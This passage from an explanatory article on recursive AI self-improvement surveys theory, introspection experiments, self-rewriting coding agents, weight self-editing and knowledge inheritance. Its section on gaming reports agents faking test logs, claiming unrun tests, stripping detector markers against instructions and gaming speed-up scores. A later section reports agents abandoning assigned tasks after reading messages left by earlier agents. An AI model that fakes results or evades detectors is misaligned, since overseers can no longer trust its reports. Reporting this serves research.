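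An agent might also accept high probability in place of proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano and others showed that a system can hold almost exactly accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a partial way round the obstacle, but it didn't come with a design for an agent that would act on those beliefs. In 2016 MIRI researchers published *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them and improves these probabilities over time. A logical inductor comes to trust its own later judgements, but the guarantees hold only in the long run, so its probabilities at any given moment could be badly wrong. Applying logical induction to successors has proved difficult, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a later post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

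How much Löb's theorem matters depends on how much certainty self-improvement requires. People design better computers without being able to prove that their own reasoning is sound. Similarly, the theorem doesn't stop an AI from building a better successor based on good evidence rather than proof. The theorem becomes a serious problem if a system will make so many changes, or such consequential ones, that ordinary confidence in each is not enough.

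### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general method can always decide whether a program's answers have a given property, unless every program's answers have it or none do. Some programs give better answers than the old version and some don't, so no method can correctly judge every possible rewrite.

A method that works on some rewrites is still possible. A checker may return "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a system can discard any change that gets an "unknown". Programmers already prove useful facts about particular programs, for example that a sorting routine sorts every list.

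Rice's theorem also concerns programs that can run for any length of time on infinitely many inputs. If the set of inputs is finite and running time is limited, a system can settle the question by running the program. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about machines with limited lifetimes, and Zhang and colleagues avoid the theorem by judging changes only over a limited number of steps.

Even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test completely. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. In practice, a system has to test a sample or find an argument that covers many cases at once.

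### Can language models report their own internal states?

A system's understanding of itself can be useful even if it falls well short of proof. If a language model had some direct knowledge of how it works, it might make better guesses about what to change. But models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can describe an inner life convincingly whether or not the description is accurate.

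*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by planting a known state in the model. Lindsey, at Anthropic, recorded a model's *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes a particular text, while it answered a request about a word such as "dust". He subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and, if so, what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and identified the concept correctly.

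Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported injections about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength, and the released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. The models often failed to report weak injections, while strong ones could take over the answer. For example, injecting "vegetables" led the model to write "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

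A model may score low partly because it tends not to report what it detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reported only 0.3% of injections by default. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6%.

It is less clear what the models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the activations unchanged and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. They couldn't tell the two cases apart even when "the text was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. The models may have detected only that something was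 unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude only that these tests haven't established introspection, not that models lack it.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers more favourable evidence. In its tests, the models' reports depended on injected changes even though the visible text stayed the same, which the study interprets as a functional form of self-monitoring.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they altered the first layer, but only 37.7% when they altered a layer slightly later. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read the activations, scored 99.1% on the first-layer changes. Even a probe on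 the untrained network found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. The answer was therefore easy to read from the activations, so a good score on this task needn't reflect a broad ability to inspect them.

Some states are harder for a model to report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected "pain" changed models' behaviour and remained detectable in their activations. The models reported it no more often than in matched control trials, except in one case, where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. They could learn to name it without error, though, so training may give models an ability they don't otherwise show.

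Predicting one's own behaviour is closer to what redesign requires, and the evidence that models can do this is also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

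Even perfect scores on the injection tests would be weak evidence that a model could redesign itself. A model can recognise "dust" in its activations without knowing which weights to change to become a better programmer. That knowledge also doesn't have to come from introspection. In the OLMo experiment, the probe did better than the model's own report, although the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples. An AI system could use similar tools on a copy of itself, as human researchers already use them on models.

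### Can trial and error replace understanding?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture in a July 2026 paper that a system can keep improving itself without people only if it can recover a description of itself, simulate that description, judge the result and make changes accordingly. They call this the "introspection threshold" and compare it with von Neumann's view that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. They find that current language models have only parts of the required ability, and they call this partial ability "quasi-introspection".

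They prove that a self-contained program needs a description of itself for *complete* self-modification, the ability to deliberately turn itself into any possible program. But a system can improve without being able to reach every possible design. Their proof also doesn't guarantee that a program above the threshold will get better, and they acknowledge that nobody has a single measure of where the threshold lies.

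Von Neumann's machine can improve over generations without any part of it understanding the changes. If a random error changes the description on the tape, the copier passes the error on and the constructor builds it into the next machine. Most errors do damage, but a few may add something useful, and machines with useful changes leave more descendants. Biological evolution produced human brains in much the same way, although it took billions of years.

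Understanding mainly reduces the number of trials needed to find an improvement. Suppose the invented laboratory runs 100 experiments a week. If one random change in 1,000 helps, the laboratory will find a useful one about every ten weeks. A model that understands training well enough for one in 50 of its suggestions to work would find two a week. Ordinary research knowledge could be enough for this, so the model wouldn't need to prove that a change will help or inspect its own activations.

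Trial and error can replace complete self-understanding when tests need few resources and measure the right thing, and the system can undo failures. It is much less suitable for rare but serious faults. If a new system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its makers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, provided the tests resemble those uses. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests without a failure, or some understanding of why the system works.

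## What happens when today's programs rewrite themselves?

Nearly all of today's self-rewriting programs work by trial and error. A language model proposes a change, the system tests it, keeps or discards it, and tries again. Most of these systems edit the scaffold around a model, because they can test a new scaffold without training anything. Others edit the algorithms that train and run models, and a few edit a model's weights.

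### Rewriting the scaffold

Eric Zelikman and colleagues published an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used known search methods, such as keeping several candidates and combining the best, and these beat the original on a small set of tasks. The researchers didn't call this full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself didn't change.

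Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent. They replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on a benchmark. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
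3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children attempt 200 in total.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features let the agents view part of a file, replace a single passage, or make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The underlying models did not change, nor did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

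A child can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Suppose a new editing tool is more precise but often fails to find the text it should replace. The score falls, and a system that kept only improvements would discard the tool, although one more change might fix it. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56. The system is more likely to choose agents with high scores and few children as parents, but every archived agent has some chance of being chosen.

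Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried a version with no archive, which always modified its latest working agent. It did worse because one bad change made later improvements harder. This result supports keeping old agents, but it doesn't show that an archive works better than returning to the best agent so far.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system built at the company Weco AI to improve an agent that does AI research. This inner agent gets a fixed budget to improve pieces of code, such as a program that trains a model, and sees a public score as it works. An outer agent reads the results of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one so far. The new version replaces it only if its solutions earn a higher average grade on data that the inner agent never sees.

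In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which became the new best version. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other full runs accepted only two and four rewrites, respectively. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies instead of always refining its best solution. It also reads a short summary of its past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter.

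In AIDE², the models, the grading tasks and the outer agent stayed fixed. Each improved agent became the next one to be edited, but the outer agent, which was Weco's own human-designed agent, did all the editing in this run.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves a coding agent without running candidates on benchmark tasks during the process. In each round, a model suggests seven changes to the current agent and writes each into a separate copy. Automatic checks remove copies that don't compile or start properly. The model then reads the remaining code, decides which changes complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones. If the new agent passes stricter checks, it replaces the current one.

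Over ten rounds, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The result is an average of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. Without the automatic checks, the final score was 59.4%, slightly below where it started.

### Rewriting the algorithms that train and run models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than its own scaffold. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models propose edits, the function scores them, and a database stores promising versions for the models to build on. The models, the problem and the scoring function stay fixed.

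Some of those programs help Google build AI. Google DeepMind reported that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, already in use, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because the routine accounts for about a twentieth of that time.

Gemini models therefore made it slightly cheaper to train later Gemini models. This is a feedback loop, but a 1% saving adds very little to the next cycle, and people chose what to optimise and how to score the results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that results like these don't establish autonomous, open-ended self-improvement.

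### Rewriting the weights

When a model helps to change its own weights, it usually writes training examples or settings, and a training program calculates the new weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training program. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. They also gave it a programming session in which it could read and replace most of its weights. They call this process self-rewriting.

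In each session, the model looks for a pattern in its failures and writes a small program that changes some weights. It can then run the edited and original versions on the same problems and revise the edit. The researchers' software tests the final edit once on problems the model hasn't been able to use, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw it. The network's structure, the practice problems and the grading stay fixed.

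The model edited itself in eight separate sessions, each starting from its original weights. It withdrew its edit in five of them. The edit it made in the eighth session raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Huxiu's November 2026 survey of the field wrongly describes this result as eight consecutive rounds of improvement.

That edit increased one kind of setting by the same amount in many of the network's layers. Afterwards, fewer answers ran past the limit of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). The original model often got stuck, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish answers more than it taught it new mathematics.

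Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4-billion-weight model withdrew its edits after they ruined its answers. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect whether an edit broke answers that had been correct.

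The 27B model also partly repaired a damaged copy of itself, in which the researchers had replaced part of one layer with random numbers. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model correctly identified the damaged part, but it also changed 19 other parts of the network. Its change to the damaged part alone would have raised accuracy to 55.0%.

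Fan and colleagues leave repeated self-editing to future work. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) sets up a loop for this. If a model solves more held-out problems after an edit than before it, the model keeps the edit, reads its changed weights and writes the next edit.

### Do the gains continue?

In several of these runs, most of the gain came early. In one ELITE run, the first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only 5 points, or three more tasks out of 60. At that first step, six of the seven changes each raised the score to between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own, which suggests the starting agent had serious faults that were easy to fix.

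AIDE² also slowed down. It accepted two of its first six proposals, but only five of the next 93, and none of the last 14.

A better starting agent can improve more steadily. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, using Claude Opus 5.5. The agent's score on the same 60 tasks rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. With so few tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the overall rise is more convincing than any single step.

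Scaffold improvements have a limit because the model inside stays the same. A better editing tool helps the model use more of its ability, but once the worst obstacles are gone, further changes help less. A new model can raise this limit. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into their first agent, it solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. It solved 59.5% in the best agent the system had evolved with an older model. The scaffold improvements therefore still helped with the new model, which people had supplied.

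### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's original tests, gains on one coding benchmark carried over to another. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the starting agent's 20.0%.

Ren and colleagues later got a less favourable result. They ran ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with the same model and starting agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that programs well may still produce weak descendants. The table shows the percentage of tasks each system solved, averaged over three runs.

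| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two Gödel machines gained more than 26 points on SWE-bench Pro and almost nothing elsewhere. They had used the same 60 Pro tasks to decide which agents to develop, so their final scores partly measure how well they had adapted to those tasks. ELITE hadn't used the results to guide its changes, and some of its gains carried over.

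Another comparison fits this explanation. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to keep whichever of its seven candidates scored best on 30 Pro tasks, its Pro score rose to 91.7% but its Polyglot score fell to 62.0%. They ran this version only once. The 2025 gains may have been more general because the first agent lacked basic editing tools, which help with almost any programming task.

AIDE² provides the best evidence of gains that carry over to new tasks. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on four benchmarks that hadn't been used to select them. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-designed agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. An earlier agent from the same run beat the final one on two of the four, so a higher score during the run didn't always mean better performance on other benchmarks.

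Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that models have probably seen SWE-bench in their training data, and OpenAI no longer supports SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro as benchmarks. Comparing two scaffolds that use the same model is still informative, because both benefit equally from anything the model remembers. The absolute SWE-bench scores are much weaker evidence of how well an agent would handle unfamiliar software.

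### Higher scores without better work

A system that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep changes that exploit the test. Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported that some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run, and even faked logs of the results. The researchers then asked the system to reduce these false claims and scored it on doing so. In some cases, an agent removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector registered success even though the problem remained.

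Srikanth and colleagues measured similar gaming in AIDE². They asked agents to speed up small routines that run on graphics chips, and scored each routine on its own. They then put the routines into programs that train neural networks to see how much of the speed-up remained. The starting agent gamed the score in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and Weco's human-designed agent in 39%.

Nobody had selected the agents for this improvement. Hiding the grading data from the inner agent may have helped, because tricks that raised only the public score were not rewarded. But the researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible, and the final agent still gamed the score in almost a third of cases.

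The final agent also contained a patch for a faulty grading script, which had marked a solution as failing every test if it crashed on one. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But an agent that can fix the grading can also change it in its own favour, so it is safer not to give the agent access to it.

A score can also rise by luck. If 99 rewrites are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A system that keeps the top-scoring rewrite has gained nothing, and the inflated score makes it harder for a real improvement to replace that rewrite. Repeating tests and adding new tasks reduces the problem but takes more resources.

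Designers can also try to block suspicious changes. According to Huxiu's survey, a 2026 system called RRSI limits how much each rewrite can change and uses a separate critic to look for edits that seem tailored to the benchmark. It reportedly gained up to 6.0 points on the tasks used to improve it and up to 4.3 on others.

### What does checking cost?

The original SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) reports that earlier self-evolving agents needed more than 500 hours of preparation. The agent it introduces avoids that preparation by making new tools while it works on each task.

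In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens it takes to improve an agent. Agents worked through 105 software-project tasks and 89 command-line tasks, learning as they went. Three methods repeatedly tested possible changes: Meta-Harness, which rewrites the scaffold; EvoSkill, which builds a collection of reusable skills; and RRSI. All three used more tokens to improve the agent than to do the tasks.

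Checking changes took 74.8% of the tokens used for improvement in Meta-Harness, 78.1% in EvoSkill and 93.6% in RRSI. Checking took about 61% of all the tokens RRSI used, including those used on the tasks.

A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of the three more elaborate methods in every setting, using 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the agent revised a short note about what had gone wrong, without testing whether the new note helped. It scored 4.7 points higher than an agent that learned nothing, while using 3.6% more tokens.

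A search that uses many tokens can still be worthwhile if enough later tasks benefit from it. On the command-line tasks with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, and its agents then used about 1.4 million fewer tokens across the 89 tasks than an agent that didn't learn. At that rate, it would take about 36,000 tasks to save as many tokens as the search used. Meta-Harness also raised accuracy from 69.7% to 77.5%, which could justify the search, but the note-taking agent reached 78.7%.

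The study put the elaborate methods at some disadvantage. They had only two to four recent tasks to judge each change on, and some of EvoSkill's cost came from retesting old skills as those tasks changed, a feature that Zhang, Li and Wang had added. The researchers also ran the command-line tasks in only one order. Their result shows that elaborate self-improvement can fail to justify its cost over a hundred tasks, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true over a hundred thousand.

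ELITE saves time and money by leaving out benchmark tests. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, it took about 5 hours and $8, while the Darwin Gödel Machine took 43 hours and $45. But in the run they examined closely, two of the five accepted changes made the agent worse, and the system had no way to detect this.

People provide another kind of checking. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) quotes Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, as calling verification "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems". Yang thinks a loop may stop after one turn if the AI can't tell whether its output is any good.

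### Does the improved system become better at improving?

The direct test of compounding is to give the old and new systems the same improvement job. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did something close to that. In one version of their experiment, the original agent made every change, however good the other agents became. In the full version, the improved agents made the changes. The original agent found improvements at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the full version ended with better agents on both benchmarks. This is evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. Better coding tools would plausibly help with this, since the job was to edit a program's code.

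The results were less clear for AIDE² in what Srikanth and colleagues call an "ignition test". They used the best agent from the first 50 steps of the main run as the outer agent, which proposes the rewrites, and compared it with Weco's human-designed agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point.

The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent after about 40, which could mean that the evolved agent made improvements faster. But the results varied too much between runs to tell, and the researchers call the test inconclusive. They say a clear answer would need more runs and outside tests of the final agent from each, which would be prohibitively expensive.

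## What can one generation of AI pass on to the next?

In the AIDE² experiment, each new agent started from the code of the best agent so far, so it kept the earlier improvements. Recursive self-improvement depends on this kind of inheritance, because gains can't accumulate if every successor starts from nothing. An AI system can also pass on weights, training data and notes, though each of these loses something different in the transfer.

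### Genes, culture and digital copies

Children inherit their parents' genes but not what their parents have learned, so the child of two mathematicians still has to learn to count. Useful genetic changes begin as random mutations and spread only because their carriers have more descendants, which usually takes many generations.

Culture passes on what people learn. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. As *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* explains, each generation keeps the better earlier innovations and drops the worse ones. People therefore often inherit tools and institutions that no single generation could have produced.

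*Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* notes that cultural changes include deterioration as well as improvement, and that accurate copying seems to be a crucial condition for progress. But copying may not be enough. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) put 80 children aged four to six into chains of ten. Each child saw earlier constructions made of plasticine and sticks, then tried to build as tall as possible. The chains showed no ratchet effect, meaning that improvements did not accumulate along them, although adults readily produce the effect in laboratory experiments. Reindl and Tennie argue that it requires innovation as well as accurate learning.

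A digital model can be copied more accurately than genes or culture. Its weights are a file that a computer can duplicate without error. The copy keeps everything the model learned in training, useful or not. But a perfect copy is no better than the original, so a line of AI systems needs a source of improvements just as much as a culture does.

### Hinton: mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) explains why computers can copy knowledge easily and brains can't. An engineer could build a low-power analog computer that, like a brain, learns to use the quirks of its own hardware. What it learned would work only on that hardware and would disappear with it, so Hinton calls this computation "mortal". A younger machine could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, which he describes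 as "slow and painful".

Digital computers need more energy and more precise manufacturing, but different machines can run exactly the same model. This can make a model "immortal". In a 2025 lecture summarised in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said that a network can survive the destruction of all its hardware if its connection strengths are stored somewhere. Copies running at the same time can also combine what they learn.

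An article in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, calls "exactly the same" an exaggeration, because different chips and drivers round numbers differently. This matters little for inheritance, since the stored file is identical. The article's more important point is that today's models don't learn from their users as they run, so copying the weights passes on only what training put into them.

### How long would it take to say what a model knows?

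A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 100 billion bits a second can send the model in 160 seconds.

Speech is much slower. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that it averages about 39 bits a second, with little difference between languages. The researchers multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. The 17 languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, so to carry 39 bits a second, speakers would need about 7.8 syllables a second at the low end and 4.9 at the high end. At 39 bits a second, a person speaking without a break would take some 13,000 years to transmit the model.

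That figure exaggerates the difference, because weights hold far less knowledge than their raw size suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies containing facts such as birthdays and employers. They calculated that, to recall the facts as accurately as they did, the models had to hold a minimum of about 2 bits of information per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding each weight to 8 bits lost none of this knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

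Other methods give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much the models helped to compress them. They estimated that the models could memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per weight in a different small-model experiment. The table applies each estimate to a trillion weights.

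| Information per weight | Basis | Time to say it at 39 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Raw file size | 13,000 years |
| 3.6 bits | Morris and colleagues | 2,900 years |
| 2 bits | Allen-Zhu and Li | 1,600 years |
| 0.8 bits | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 650 years |

Even by the lowest estimate, speech takes more than 100 million times as long as the link. All three experiments used models with far fewer than a trillion weights and measured stored facts or random data rather than skills such as programming. The example also compares ways of sending information rather than ways of teaching, and a human teacher can leave out everything the student already knows or can work out.

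### Starting a new model from old weights

Developers can improve a copy of a model by training it further. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a Google DeepMind paper, Sunehag (2026) treats gaining a capability as a task in itself and asks how much computation it takes from a given starting point. Starting from a trained model can take far less computation than starting from random weights. However, further training can overwrite old skills, and the successor may inherit its predecessor's flaws or unintended aims.

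The main difficulty is that old weights rarely fit a new architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the network). For example, a layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 needs a grid of about 16.8 million weights. If a redesign uses 5,120 numbers instead, the grid needs about 26.2 million. The old weights would fill 64% of the new grid, and nothing in the old model determines the rest. If a redesign replaces the layer with a different kind of calculation, the old weights may be useless, because each weight works only in combination with the others.

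Developers can sometimes enlarge a network without changing its answers. For example, they can add a layer that contributes zero until training changes it. Most redesigns don't allow this, so the successor usually has to go through pre-training again. A system that improves its own architecture therefore often can't pass on its knowledge by copying its weights, and has to use slower methods.

The work of replacing a system also depends on how much of the old behaviour the new system must preserve. Sunehag considers a replacement that must give the same responses as the old system in a fixed list of cases. If those responses have no pattern that allows a shorter description, the replacement has to store every one, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. If the replacement can still read the old system's store, it needs only a small adapter program. By the same reasoning,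 a laboratory that kept facts in a database could change a model's architecture without teaching the new model all those facts again, though the new model would still have to learn to use the database.

### Distillation: learning from an older model's outputs

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an old one, the teacher, so it works even when the two have different architectures. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might assign a probability of 90% to Canberra, 7% to Sydney and 2% to Melbourne. The training program adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities are similar. These probabilities contain more information than the right answer alone, including which wrong answers are plausible. If a laboratory has the teacher's text but not its probabilities, it can train the student on the text instead.

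Distillation is much like the teaching that Hinton calls slow and painful, except that both machines are digital. The teacher model can produce millions of examples, but the student model still needs a training run to learn from them. Distillation also loses whatever the examples don't show. If none of them involves Portuguese, the student may not learn the teacher's Portuguese.

A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to surpass it, but one trained on the teacher's best work may. Suppose the teacher solves a certain kind of programming problem in 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem, at least one will succeed about 89% of the time. A program can test the solutions and train the student on those that pass, and the student may then succeed on its first attempt much more often than the teacher did. Sunehag cites a related method, *expert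 iteration*, in which a model trains on the results of a search. In both cases, the improvement comes from extra computation and a reliable way to judge the results; if the tests accept bad solutions, the student learns those too.

### What happens when models train on model-written data?

Selected solutions are one kind of *synthetic data*, or data that models produce. Models can also write exercises and conversations or rephrase existing web pages. A network of almost any design can train on text, so synthetic data can transfer knowledge to a redesigned successor.

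The main danger is *model collapse*, in which models get worse as successive generations train on more synthetic data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that they showed indiscriminate use of model-written data causes "irreversible defects", in which rare events vanish and the models' behaviour becomes much narrower.

Suppose a regional word appears in one of 1,000 sentences. A model trains on them and writes 1,000 new sentences, with a one-in-1,000 chance of using the word in each. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If each later model trains only on the previous model's sentences, a lost word can't return, and the chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%. Rare genes can disappear from a population by chance in the same way, through what biologists call genetic drift.

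Larger samples delay this loss but don't prevent it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follow a bell curve. When synthetic samples completely replace real ones, the expected gap between the model and the original data keeps growing, at first roughly in proportion to the square of the number of generations.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers can keep the real data and add each generation's output to it, rather than throw away the old data. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a set of numbers, then generates a new set of the same size around its estimate.

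- If each generation uses only the newest set, every round adds the same amount to the expected squared error. After ten rounds, the error is ten times what it was after the first.
- If each generation uses all the sets so far, the newest is half the data in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. The added error shrinks to a quarter of the original amount, then a ninth, then a sixteenth. After ten rounds, the total is 1.55 times the first error, and it never reaches 1.65.

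Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% makes a difference, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability requires a large enough share. *Context Collapse* describes theoretical work on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

The conflict comes partly from different definitions of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues were concerned with models that deteriorate, whereas strong model collapse means that extra data stops helping. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a third definition, in which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could collapse and still be better than its predecessor. For recursive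 self-improvement, the comparison with the predecessor matters more.

Developers still use synthetic data despite fears of model collapse. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes software for producing such data, cites a Hugging Face guide to generating trillions of tokens. *Context Collapse* reports criticism that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training conditions, and newer methods try to avoid those conditions.

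In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), only training examples pass from one model to the next. The method starts with a set of verified examples, which can come from people. In each round, the system generates a large pool of questions and selects those that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified labeller supplies the answers. The system then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on all the examples so far, so damage to one model's weights can't pass directly to the next. However, the labeller adds its own knowledge, so any improvement comes partly from outside the line of models.

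Accidental use of synthetic data is harder to control. The internet contains more and more model-written text that readers can't distinguish from human writing, so new collections of web pages mix the two. Older collections and reliable records of where text came from are therefore more valuable.

### Code, research notes and stored memory

Code can remain useful after almost any change to the model. In the invented laboratory, model B could run the faster training program that model A wrote, even if their architectures were completely different. B wouldn't need to understand the program to benefit from it. Sunehag gives the example of NumPy, a Python library that can solve systems of linear equations, so developers don't have to write the numerical procedure themselves.

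Research notes can preserve what code usually leaves out, such as which experiments failed and why. But they contain only what someone wrote down, and a later model has to find, read and interpret them each time. A large archive is of little use to an agent with a small context window and a poor search tool. Notes can also pass on unwanted goals. Sunehag describes incidents at OpenAI in 2026 in which agents left messages in shared files, and agents in later runs abandoned their assigned tasks to join the projects those messages described.

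Keeping a memory up to date also takes work. Suppose a set of notes takes 100 hours to write, saves 5 hours on every later project and needs 1 hour of upkeep per project. After 25 projects, the notes will have saved as much time as they took to write and maintain. But if they help only with the first, second, fourth and eighth projects, and so on, with the gap doubling each time, the upkeep will eventually take more time than the notes save.

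### When does inherited knowledge make the next improvement cheaper?

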